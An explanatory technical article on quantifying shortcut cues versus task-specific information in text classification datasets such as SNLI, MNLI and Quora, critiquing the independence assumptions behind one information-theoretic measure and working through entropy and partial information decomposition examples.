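# Measuring shortcut information and task-specific information in text classification datasets

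## Shortcuts in text datasets and the information measures used to count them

Researchers train and compare language models on text classification datasets, which pair each text with a label. A model can often predict the labels partly from surface cues that have little to do with the task. For example, MNLI is a dataset about whether a first sentence implies a second, and one of its pairs is "You have access to the facts." and "The facts are accessible to you." The correct label is "entailment", because the first sentence implies the second. But both sentences also contain *the*, *to* and *you*, so a program that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences share enough common words gets this pair right too. In *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021) start from this example and try to measure how much information about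 the label remains across a whole dataset after accounting for such cues.

A rule of this kind is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. Shortcut learning occurs when training produces such a rule instead of the intended one. In the paper's toy example, a small network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned location. Three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on pictures of the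 same kind could distinguish them. A number computed from a dataset can measure how well a cue predicts the label, but people have to decide whether the cue is a shortcut, because that depends on which rule they intended. A shortcut variable, X_s, is therefore a feature computed from the text that predicts the label and that someone has judged irrelevant to the task.

Word overlap is the standard example of a shortcut in text. A model that relies on it predicts entailment whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the pair "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", for which this rule is correct. If the judge and the actor trade places in the first sentence, the rule still predicts entailment, but wrongly. Training on MNLI does little to discourage the rule. McCoy and colleagues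 counted 2,158 training pairs with this overlap that are labeled entailment and 261 that have a different label, so the rule is right on 89% of them.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found much the same in Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In about 1,000 of its pairs, the two questions use exactly the same words, and 80% of those pairs are paraphrases. After training on Quora's pairs, BERT, a pretrained language model, scored over 90% on Quora's own pairs but 33% on new pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" A more recent paper, *UNMASK* (2026), describes a method in which a language model proposes shortcuts and a causal test then checks them.

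### The datasets

Seven datasets supply most of the measurements. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs of sentences. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote three new captions, one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. The original caption (the premise) and each new one (the hypothesis) form a pair labeled entailment, neutral or contradiction. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs made the same way, with premises from ten genres of speech and writing. Because workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, the three labels are almost equally common in both datasets.

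Quora Question Pairs has about 404,000 pairs of questions, each labelled as matching in meaning or not. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which includes the dataset in a suite of language tasks, reports that 63% of the pairs do not match. IMDB (50,000 film reviews) and Yelp (598,000 customer reviews) label each review positive or negative. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built the Yelp set from star ratings, with equal numbers of each label. CoLA, from *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018), has 10,657 example sentences from the linguistics literature, labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. For the hate speech set DWMW17, named after its makers' initials, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*,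 collected tweets containing words from a hate speech lexicon. Crowd workers labelled 24,802 of these tweets as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither.

### Classifiers that receive only the hypothesis

In SNLI and MNLI, the label describes the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. A classifier given only part of the input is called a partial-input baseline. One that receives only the hypothesis should therefore do little better than a classifier that always predicts the most common label. Two groups tested this in parallel in 2018.

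*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as a bag of words and two-word sequences. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran a recurrent neural network designed for sentence pairs on only the hypotheses from ten datasets.

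| Dataset | Most common label | fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | Recurrent network (Poliak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues scored MNLI on its development data because its test labels are not public. Their network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On one of those six, about the semantic roles of words, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.

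Gururangan and colleagues traced the cues to the habits of the crowd workers. To write an entailed sentence, workers generalised, for example by changing a dog to an animal. For a neutral sentence they added a purpose, and for a contradiction they often used *no* or *nobody*. Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Any single word identifies only a small share of examples, and none of the five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of them. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and on MNLI and tested it on inference pairs that they had built by hand. It scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance, which suggests that the cues come from the way workers wrote SNLI and MNLI and not from inference itself.

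It is less clear how serious a problem a high hypothesis-only score is. Some of the score may come from knowledge of the world, which Poliak and colleagues allow could be a legitimate part of understanding language. The score also doesn't measure how a classifier behaves when given both sentences. To study that, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into those fastText got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard). The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. That is plausible, though pairs that one classifier gets wrong may be harder for other reasons too, and 72.7% is still about twice the rate of guessing.

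A small gap between the partial-input and full-input scores is also ambiguous, because it can occur when the partial input reveals most of the label or when the full model performs poorly. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) presents a harder inference dataset that illustrates the second case. On its later rounds, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, barely beat its own hypothesis-only version because the full model did poorly, even though the hypotheses revealed little about the labels.

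### Why accuracy is a poor unit

When the input is useless, accuracy equals the frequency of the most common class, which varies between datasets (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022, *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*). A higher hypothesis-only accuracy therefore does not always mean a stronger shortcut. In one of Poliak and colleagues' ten datasets, on adjectives added to or removed from a sentence, hypothesis-only accuracy is 85.3%, compared with 69.0% in SNLI. But the network gave every pair in the adjective dataset the most common label, so its gain over that baseline was zero, compared with 34.7 points on SNLI.

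The number of labels also affects the accuracy of constant guessing. When Bowman and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, this accuracy rose from about a third to 66% on SNLI, with no change to any text. To handle label imbalance, GLUE uses a correlation coefficient for CoLA and reports an F1 score alongside accuracy for Quora. These metrics help within each dataset, but they don't put the datasets on a common scale.

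Accuracy is also not additive across cues. Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels and two cues that each agree with the label 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both cues are right on 64% of the texts. They disagree on 32%, and a guess is right on half of those, so the best accuracy from the two cues together is 64% plus 16%, or 80%. The second cue therefore does not improve accuracy, but it does show which predictions are more reliable. The prediction is right 94% of the time when the cues agree and 50% of the time when they disagree. Accuracy does not reflect this difference because it measures only how often the top guess is correct, not how much confidence each guess deserves.

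### Entropy, mutual information and loss

Information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948, replaces the count of correct guesses with a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of the label Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over the labels and p(y) is the share of texts with label y. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one bit is 0.693 nats. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally common, and for m labels the maximum is log m, so 0.693 nats for two labels and 1.099 for three. This label entropy is the uncertainty before anyone reads anything, and no text can supply more information about the label than that. The label shares above give the following values.

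| Dataset | Labels | Most common label | H(Y), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3 | 34% | 1.10 |
| MNLI | 3 | 35% | 1.10 |
| Yelp | 2 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Quora Question Pairs | 2 | 63% | 0.66 |
| DWMW17 | 3 | 76% | about 0.65 |
| CoLA | 2 | 70.5% | 0.61 |

DWMW17 has three labels and still starts with less uncertainty than Yelp, because three quarters of its tweets fall under one of them.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after one has seen some variable X:

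H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x, y) log p(y | x).

If X is the whole text, this is the residual uncertainty, which may be above zero because people can reasonably disagree about how to label some texts. In SNLI, all five annotators agreed on only 58% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues sent out for relabelling.

In the two-label example, the label entropy is 0.693 nats. After one sees the first cue, the label matches it with probability 0.8, and the uncertainty falls to −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.500 nats. The difference is the mutual information between cue and label,

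I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

so the cue carries 0.193 nats. That is 28% of the label entropy, although the cue has moved accuracy three fifths of the way from a coin toss to perfection.

Mutual information is an average over the whole dataset, so a strong but rare cue contributes little to it. For example, four in five Quora pairs with identical words are paraphrases, against 37% of all pairs, but they make up only about one pair in 400. Whether two questions use exactly the same words therefore provides only roughly 0.001 nats of information about the label. A model could still misclassify nearly every scrambled question that a user typed.

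To add a second variable without counting anything twice, one conditions on the first. The conditional mutual information

I(Y; X₂ | X₁) = H(Y | X₁) − H(Y | X₁, X₂)

is what X₂ contributes to someone who already knows X₁. With both 80% cues in hand, the remaining uncertainty is 0.374 nats, so the second cue adds 0.126. Its contribution is smaller than the 0.193 it carries alone, because the two cues partly repeat each other, and the total comes to 0.193 + 0.126 = 0.319 nats. Sums of this form always balance, whatever the variables.

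All these formulas use the true probabilities p, which nobody knows for a real dataset. What researchers have is a trained classifier that assigns its own probabilities q, and its cross-entropy loss on N held-out texts,

loss = −(1/N) Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ),

which is the average of the negative log-probability it gave to the correct label. With enough texts, the loss approaches H(Y | X) plus a penalty for the mismatch between p and q. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

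KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)],

and it is never negative. A classifier that trusts the 80% cue exactly as far as it deserves, with probability 0.8, has a loss of 0.500 nats, equal to the conditional entropy. One that follows the same cue with probability 0.95 has the same accuracy and a loss of 0.640. The extra 0.140 is KL divergence, the price of overconfidence.

With these definitions one can put the problem of the MNLI pair in exact terms. Since the shortcut variable X_s is itself a function of the text X, the information that the text adds to the shortcut is

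I(Y; X | X_s) = H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X).

If the full text determined every label in the two-label example, 0.500 of the original 0.693 nats would remain after the first cue. Zhu and colleagues' task-specific information is an attempt to measure the same remainder in real datasets, where neither entropy is available directly. The remainder is the information about the label that the rest of the text supplies once the shortcut is known.

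## Dividing label information between a shortcut and the rest of the text

The remainder I(Y; X | X_s) is the information the whole text provides about the label, minus what the shortcut already provides. Zhu and colleagues arrive at the same formula, but they start by dividing the text into two parts and define task-specific information as what one of those parts provides about the label. The two quantities are equal only under conditions that most of the datasets they measured cannot meet.

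### The definition and its derivation

Zhu and colleagues write each text as X = f(X_s, X_t). X_s is the shortcut variable, for example the share of tokens that are punctuation marks, which is 2 in 14 for the pair about the facts. X_t is the task-specific part, or whatever has to join X_s to make up the text. They call X_t unmeasurable and let f be any way of composing the two. They also assume that X_s and X_t are independent, so that knowing one is no help in guessing the other. Task-specific information (TSI) is then

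TSI = I(Y; X_t).

Nobody observes X_t, so nobody can compute this directly. The derivation gets rid of X_t, starting from the equation

p(Y | X) = p(Y | X_s) p(Y | X_t) · p(X_s) p(X_t) / [p(X) p(Y)].

If the two parts are independent, p(X) equals p(X_s) p(X_t), and the fraction shrinks to 1/p(Y). Rearranging gives

p(Y | X_t) / p(Y) = p(Y | X) / p(Y | X_s).

The average logarithm of the left side is I(Y; X_t), by the definition of mutual information. The average logarithm of the right side is a difference of two conditional entropies, so

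I(Y; X_t) = H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X).

Both terms on the right involve only data that can be given to a classifier, so the losses of two trained classifiers can approximate them.

Like any mutual information, TSI lies between 0 and the label entropy H(Y). Zhu and colleagues explain that it equals H(Y) when X_t alone determines the label, and 0 when the shortcut is sufficient for classification. TSI is an average per text, so they can compare datasets of different sizes. It is only an amount, so it does not describe what kind of knowledge the task requires.

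Their reading of a zero difference is a little too generous. If someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin, H(Y | X_s) and H(Y | X) would both equal H(Y), and the difference would be zero even though the shortcut predicts nothing. A zero difference means that the rest of the text adds nothing to the shortcut, but the shortcut may still not solve the task.

### A split that needs no assumptions

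The right-hand side of the result has a meaning of its own, whatever one thinks of the derivation. For any shortcut variable computed from the text,

H(Y) = I(Y; X_s) + I(Y; X | X_s) + H(Y | X).

The three terms are the shortcut part, the remainder and the residual uncertainty. To check the sum, write it as

[H(Y) − H(Y | X_s)] + [H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X)] + H(Y | X),

where everything except H(Y) cancels. This is the chain rule for information. It uses only the fact that anyone who has the text can work out the shortcut from it. None of the three terms can be negative, and the middle one is exactly the difference in Zhu and colleagues' result.

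The remainder cannot exceed H(Y | X_s), the uncertainty about the label that is left once the shortcut is known. For the 80% cue in the earlier two-label example, it is therefore at most 0.500 nats. TSI as defined does not have this limit, and it equals H(Y) whenever X_t determines the label, however good the shortcut is. The remainder equals H(Y) only if the text determines the label and the shortcut gives no information about it.

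Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use a similar remainder. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measure what a network's internal representation of a word adds to a simpler baseline B, such as the word's identity. Their measure is H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, representation), where Y might be the word's part of speech. The baseline has to appear in both terms because a representation can do worse than the baseline in a direct comparison and still add information. This would happen if it encoded the part of speech only for words whose identity leaves it open, since most words are not ambiguous. The problem doesn't arise with a whole text and a shortcut, because the text already contains the shortcut. H(Y | X_s, X) therefore equals H(Y | X), and the conditional quantity is H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X).

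So the difference of entropies is sound. What remains in doubt is whether it equals I(Y; X_t).

### A second independence assumption

Zhu and colleagues state that X_s and X_t are independent. In their slides for the paper, Zhu and colleagues treat this as a consequence of what they mean by a shortcut. But the opening equation of the derivation depends on a different condition. By Bayes' rule,

p(Y | X) = p(X | Y) p(Y) / p(X).

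Getting from here to a product of p(Y | X_s) and p(Y | X_t) requires replacing p(X | Y) with p(X_s | Y) p(X_t | Y), which is valid only if X_s and X_t are independent among texts that share a label. Independence across the whole dataset neither implies this nor follows from it.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, had already derived nearly the same product from the second condition. To train models that avoid a known shortcut, they first train a "bias-only" model on the shortcut. They then train the main model in combination with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities, so that the main model does not need to learn the shortcut again. They assume that the shortcut and the rest of the example are independent given the label. They do not need independence across the dataset, because they rescale the product for each text so that its probabilities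 sum to one. Zhu and colleagues' independence assumption is equivalent to assuming that no rescaling is necessary.

Multiplying the label probabilities given by the cue and the task feature, then dividing by the label's base rate, can produce a value above 1. For example, suppose two labels are equally common, the cue is right 80% of the time, the task feature is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When both point to "positive", this formula gives that label a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.44. Rescaling the values for the two labels so that they sum to 1 gives the correct probability, 0.973.

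Clark and colleagues warn that the assumption of independence given the label "will often be too strong", and they built a dataset that violates it. They added two artificial tokens to the hypotheses in MNLI. In 80% of the examples, the opening token named the correct label with 90% probability and the closing token was "0". In the other 20%, the opening token was random and the closing token was "1". The bias-only model read only the opening token. After training, when the closing token was "1", the main model gave the label named by the opening token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with one third for a model unaffected by the cue. It had learned to counteract the bias-only model in the cases where that model was unreliable. In a variant where the main model could adjust the weight given to the bias-only model, the average was 34.5%.

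### Why two labels rule it out

The derivation thus needs both conditions at once, and for a dataset with two labels this is nearly impossible. Let a be the share of texts with label 1. Pick any value s of the shortcut, and let u₁ and u₀ be its probabilities under label 1 and label 0. Pick any value t of the task-specific part, and let v₁ and v₀ be its probabilities in the same way. Independence given the label, independence across the dataset, and the subtraction of one equation from the other give three lines:

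p(s, t) = a u₁v₁ + (1 − a) u₀v₀

p(s, t) = [a u₁ + (1 − a) u₀] [a v₁ + (1 − a) v₀]

a(1 − a)(u₁ − u₀)(v₁ − v₀) = 0

Since both labels occur, a(1 − a) is not zero, so for every s and t, one of the other two factors must be zero. If even one value of the shortcut is more common under one label than under the other, then every value of X_t must be equally common under both, and X_t carries no information about the label.

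Two features that both correlate with the label also tend to correlate with each other. The 80% cue and the 90% feature agree on 74% of texts, but would agree on only half if they were independent.

This property is called singleton transitivity, or weak transitivity, in the theory of graphical models. Judea Pearl showed in 1988 that it always holds for binary distributions, as *Faithfulness of Probability Distributions and Graphs* (2017) notes. The three lines above are slightly more general because they require only the label to be binary. X_s can be a fraction, and X_t can be nearly the entire text.

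Zhu and colleagues report scores for four datasets, three of which have two labels: IMDB, Yelp and Quora Question Pairs. Their equation for TSI can follow from the two conditions on these three datasets only if X_s carries no label information, so that it isn't a shortcut, or X_t carries none, so that TSI is zero. Neither case is likely. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, analyses a small artificial grammar and concludes that individual features of a text correlate with the label except in very rare circumstances.

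### Three labels allow an exception

With three labels, both conditions can hold while both parts carry information. Suppose the labels are equally common. A cue appears in 90% of the texts with the first label, 10% with the second and 50% with the third. A task feature appears in 70%, 70% and 10%, independently of the cue within each label. Each of them appears in half of all texts, and the two appear together in

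(0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 3 = 0.25,

which is what independence requires. The derivation then works. The label entropy is 1.099 nats, the cue carries 0.245, and the difference H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X) is 0.178, the same as I(Y; X_t).

Such examples date back to at least 1963. *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs* (Jiang, Ding and Geng, 2014) reproduces a table of 28 counts that Birch published that year. Two yes-or-no variables in the table are unrelated overall and at each of the three values of a third variable, but both are associated with the third.

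MNLI has three labels, so the proof does not rule out Zhu and colleagues' equation there, but the equation holds only if the balance is exact. If the cue in the example appeared in 60% of texts with the third label instead of 50%, the two features would appear together in 25.3% of texts, while independence would require 26.7%. Nothing in the way workers wrote MNLI's hypotheses would produce such a balance, so the equation would hold for MNLI only by coincidence.

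### The gap between the difference and TSI

One can calculate how far the difference of entropies lies from TSI. What X_t reveals about the label and the shortcut together does not depend on which of them one counts first, so

I(X_t; X_s) + I(X_t; Y | X_s) = I(X_t; Y) + I(X_t; X_s | Y).

If the text and the pair (X_s, X_t) determine each other, as the derivation also takes for granted, I(X_t; Y | X_s) is the remainder, and

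I(Y; X | X_s) = I(Y; X_t) + I(X_s; X_t | Y) − I(X_s; X_t).

The last two terms are the error in using the difference to estimate TSI. If the shortcut and the rest of the text are independent across the dataset, as Zhu and colleagues state, the final term is zero and the difference either equals TSI or overstates it. Clark and colleagues instead assume that the two are independent given the label, which makes the middle term zero, so the difference either equals TSI or understates it.

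How the texts and labels arose determines which condition is closer to the truth. When two unrelated things both influence an outcome, they become dependent among cases with the same outcome. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) gives the example of trauma and disease as separate causes of death. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease, even if trauma and disease are unrelated in the population.

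In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show that if a model's predictions stay the same when an irrelevant attribute of the text changes, they must satisfy an independence condition that depends on the causal structure of the data. If the label shapes the text, as a film's star rating shapes its review, the predictions must be independent of the attribute given the label. If the text shapes the label, as a product review shapes the number of readers who vote it helpful, and a common cause links the attribute to the label, the predictions must be independent of the attribute without conditioning on the label. They call the two conditions "generally incompatible".

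By this reasoning, independence given the label is the more natural assumption for IMDB and Yelp, whose reviewers have an opinion before they write, and for MNLI, whose workers knew the label before they wrote the hypothesis. The difference would then tend to understate TSI for these datasets. For Quora, where people judged existing questions, it could instead overstate TSI. These are only tendencies, because real cues may satisfy neither condition.

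### Worked cases

A hypothetical dataset contains four short, equally common reviews, which call the film "good", "not good", "bad" or "not bad". X_s records whether the review contains *not*, and X_t is the adjective. The two are independent, as Zhu and colleagues require. Half of the reviews with "good" are positive and half are negative, so the adjective alone reveals nothing about the label, and TSI is 0. Knowing only whether *not* is present also leaves the label completely uncertain, but reading the whole review removes all 0.693 nats of that uncertainty. This is the XOR pattern from logic, in which the answer depends on whether two inputs differ and neither input is informative alone.

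The example also shows a problem with the definition, because the framework does not require X_t to be the adjective. X_t could equally be the overall opinion of the review. The opinion is also independent of *not*, since half of the reviews with *not* are positive, and anyone who knows the opinion and whether *not* is present can reconstruct the review. With this choice, TSI is 0.693. The same texts, labels and shortcut can therefore give either the lowest or the highest possible TSI, while the difference is 0.693 in both cases.

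In this dataset, the word *not* alone does not help predict the label, so it is not yet a shortcut. It becomes one if 80% of reviews use "good", both among those that contain *not* and among those that don't. Guessing "negative" whenever *not* appears, and "positive" otherwise, is then right 80% of the time. The shortcut provides 0.193 nats of label information, and the remainder is 0.500 nats. The adjective alone still provides no information about the label, so TSI is still 0 when X_t is the adjective.

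Real texts contain similar patterns. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes cues that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, from cues that even a perfect reader needs but that don't determine the label alone. Negation is its main example of the second kind. Eisenstein makes the related point that a feature can be uncorrelated with the label even though changing the feature would change the label. In each of the four reviews, replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the opinion.

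The opposite error occurs when the task feature duplicates the cue. Suppose a paraphrase dataset has equally common labels, and two questions share most of their words exactly when they mean the same thing. Let X_s be whether word overlap is high or low, and let X_t be whether the meanings match. X_t determines the label, so TSI is 0.693 nats. Overlap also determines the label, so the difference is 0, even though a reader who understood the questions and ignored the overlap would make no mistakes.

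No real dataset is that extreme, but overlap and meaning do change together. Joshi and colleagues start from the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", which the premise entails. Changing "doctor" to "guard" in the hypothesis lowers the overlap and also changes the label to neutral. The words that produce the overlap also carry the meaning, so it is hard to see how to divide such a pair into an overlap part and an independent remainder.

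The case of the 80% cue and the 90% task feature lies between these extremes. In this case, the labels are equally common, and the two features are independent given the label.

- The shortcut part is 0.193 nats, as before, which leaves 0.500.
- The two features agree on 74% of texts. The label they both indicate is then right with probability 0.973, which leaves 0.124 nats of uncertainty.
- They disagree on 26% of texts. The task feature is then right with probability 0.692, which leaves 0.617 nats.
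- The residual uncertainty is 0.74 × 0.124 + 0.26 × 0.617 = 0.252 nats.
- The remainder is 0.500 − 0.252 = 0.248 nats.

The task feature alone reduces the uncertainty from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, so I(Y; X_t) is 0.368. The difference of entropies is therefore about a third smaller than TSI. The gap of 0.120 nats equals I(X_s; X_t), the information the two features carry about each other.

That 0.120 nats goes to whichever feature is counted first. Starting with the cue gives 0.193 + 0.248, and starting with the task feature gives 0.368 + 0.073, both of which add up to 0.441 nats. The chain rule above counts the shortcut first, so it assigns to the shortcut all the label information the shortcut carries, including any that the rest of the text also carries. *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) divides the information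 more finely, into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, which keeps such overlaps separate.

All values in the table are in nats. X_t is the adjective in the first two rows.

| Case | Shortcut part | Remainder | Residual uncertainty | TSI as defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reviews, equally common | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Same reviews, 80% with "good" | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Task feature duplicates the cue | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
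| 80% cue and 90% task feature | 0.193 | 0.248 | 0.252 | 0.368 |
| Three labels, exact balance | 0.245 | 0.178 | 0.676 | 0.178 |

In each row the first three numbers add up to the label entropy, apart from rounding. The remainder equals TSI only in the last row.

### What a user of the difference can claim

If the true entropies are known, the difference is the average amount by which the rest of the text reduces uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the shortcut. This holds for any number of labels and any relation between the parts. It also allows comparisons between datasets. If the difference is larger for MNLI than for Quora, then reading the text adds more label information to the chosen shortcuts in MNLI than in Quora. This conditional reading fits Zhu and colleagues' description of their score as linguistic knowledge "modulo" a set of shortcuts, but not their other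 description of it as knowledge that is independent of the shortcuts.

A text can have substantial task content even when the difference is small. In another of their synthetic datasets, Clark and colleagues added a token to the start of each MNLI hypothesis. The token gave the correct label 80% of the time and was independent of the original sentences given the label. If the original sentences determine every label and the wrong tokens are evenly divided, the sentences carry 1.099 nats about the label, with or without the token. Treating the token as the shortcut lowers the difference by 0.460 nats, to 0.639, even though a reader would have to understand the same things as before.

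A large difference also does not show that the task requires much knowledge of language, because the remainder includes every cue left out of X_s. In Clark and colleagues' dataset with two added tokens, the closing token indicates whether the opening one is reliable. If the opening token is the shortcut and a model can read only the two tokens, the closing token contributes 0.131 nats to the remainder. The closing token carries no information about the label on its own, and it is unrelated to whether one sentence implies another.

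## Information that is unique, shared or present only in combination

The 80% cue and the 90% task feature together carry 0.441 nats about the label, and the chain rule divides that total differently depending on which feature comes first. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, divides the total into four parts that don't depend on the order:

- Uni(X_s), the unique information that only the shortcut provides
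- Uni(X_t), the unique information that only the task-specific part provides
- Red, the redundant information that either of them provides alone
- Syn, the synergistic information that they provide only together

*Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) illustrates unique, redundant and synergistic information with three independent coin tosses, A, B and C. The aim is to learn all three results from two sources. The first source contains A, B and an encrypted version of C, and the second contains B and the encryption key. A is one bit of unique information because only the first source contains it. B is one redundant bit because both sources contain it. C is one synergistic bit because neither the encrypted toss nor the key on its own reveals anything about C.

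Three equations connect the parts to mutual information:

I(Y; X_s) = Uni(X_s) + Red

I(Y; X_t) = Uni(X_t) + Red

I(Y; X_s, X_t) = Uni(X_s) + Uni(X_t) + Red + Syn

Subtracting the first from the third gives what X_t adds for someone who already knows the shortcut:

I(Y; X_t | X_s) = Uni(X_t) + Syn

If the text and the pair (X_s, X_t) determine each other, the remainder from the chain-rule split is I(Y; X_t | X_s). The split therefore counts all redundant information as shortcut information and all synergistic information as task-specific. Zhu and colleagues' TSI, I(Y; X_t), includes the redundant information but not the synergistic information. TSI minus the remainder is thus Red − Syn, which is 0.120 nats in the 80% and 90% example.

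The three equations don't determine the four parts, because raising Red and Syn by some amount and lowering both unique parts by the same amount still satisfies all three. In the example, Red can be anything from 0.120 to 0.193 nats if no part may be negative. A decomposition therefore has to define at least one part, and the equations then determine the rest.

### Unique information as a minimum

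Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, define unique information in terms of decisions. Suppose someone has to choose an action, and the reward depends on the action and the label. The shortcut has unique information if there is at least one such problem in which a person who sees only X_s can expect a higher reward than a person who sees only X_t. Since neither person sees both features, whether such a problem exists depends only on how each feature relates to the label, not on how the features relate to each other.

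Bertschinger and colleagues argue that the amount of unique information should depend only on the same two relations. They consider every joint distribution Q of the label and the two features that satisfies

Q(Y, X_s) = P(Y, X_s) and Q(Y, X_t) = P(Y, X_t),

where P is the true distribution. They then define

Uni(X_s) = min I_Q(Y; X_s | X_t),

with the minimum taken over all such Q. Changing Q changes how the two features go together, and so changes how much the shortcut adds to the task feature. The unique information is the amount that no rearrangement can remove. Whatever the shortcut adds beyond that amount under the true distribution is synergy. The minimisation is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the overall one.

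In the 80% and 90% example the minimum for the shortcut is zero. Take the 90% feature and flip it at random one time in eight. The result agrees with the label with probability 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8, exactly like the cue. One permitted Q therefore makes the cue a noisy copy of the task feature. The two then agree on 87.5% of texts instead of 74%, and the cue adds nothing for someone who has the task feature. The equations give the other three parts:

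- Red = 0.193 − 0 = 0.193 nats
- Uni(X_t) = 0.368 − 0.193 = 0.175 nats
- Syn = 0.441 − 0.193 − 0.175 = 0.073 nats

Statisticians call the task feature Blackwell sufficient for the cue when adding noise to the task feature can produce a variable with the same relation to the label as the cue. David Blackwell proved that this is possible exactly when a person who sees the task feature can do at least as well in every decision problem as one who sees the cue.

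A cue can be much weaker than the task feature on average and still have unique information. Suppose a phrase appears in 20% of positive texts and never in negative ones. It carries 0.075 nats, about a fifth of what the 90% feature carries. But any text containing the phrase is certain to be positive, and no noisy copy of the 90% feature can provide that certainty, so the phrase has 0.012 nats of unique information. If a correct bet on "positive" gains 1, a wrong one loses 100 and declining to bet is allowed, a bettor would rather see the phrase than the 90% feature.

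The 0.073 nats of synergy in the main example arise because the cue and the task feature make independent errors, so a reader can be more confident when they agree. This counts as synergy because a reader can't tell from either feature alone whether they agree. Synergy can also arise when one feature changes the meaning of the other, as *not* does with "good", but that is not its source here.

The same method divides the information in each worked case from the previous section. Values are in nats, and X_t is the adjective in the first two rows.

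| Case | Uni(X_s) | Red | Uni(X_t) | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reviews, equally common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Same reviews, 80% with "good" | 0.193 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Task feature duplicates the cue | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% cue and 90% task feature | 0 | 0.193 | 0.175 | 0.073 |
| Three labels, exact balance | 0.245 | 0 | 0.178 | 0 |

The first two columns of numbers add up to the shortcut part of the chain-rule split, and the last two add up to the remainder. In the bottom row, the features are independent both across the dataset and within each label, as Zhu and colleagues' derivation of TSI requires. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that redundancy is zero whenever both conditions hold, and the equations then imply that synergy is zero too. The derivation therefore applies only when redundancy and synergy, the two parts that make the problem difficult, are both zero.

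### Disagreement over the definition

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and finds no consensus on the best one. Researchers have proposed many properties that a measure of redundancy should have, and some of these contradict each other. Some measures allow negative parts, which their proponents interpret as misinformation about the target.

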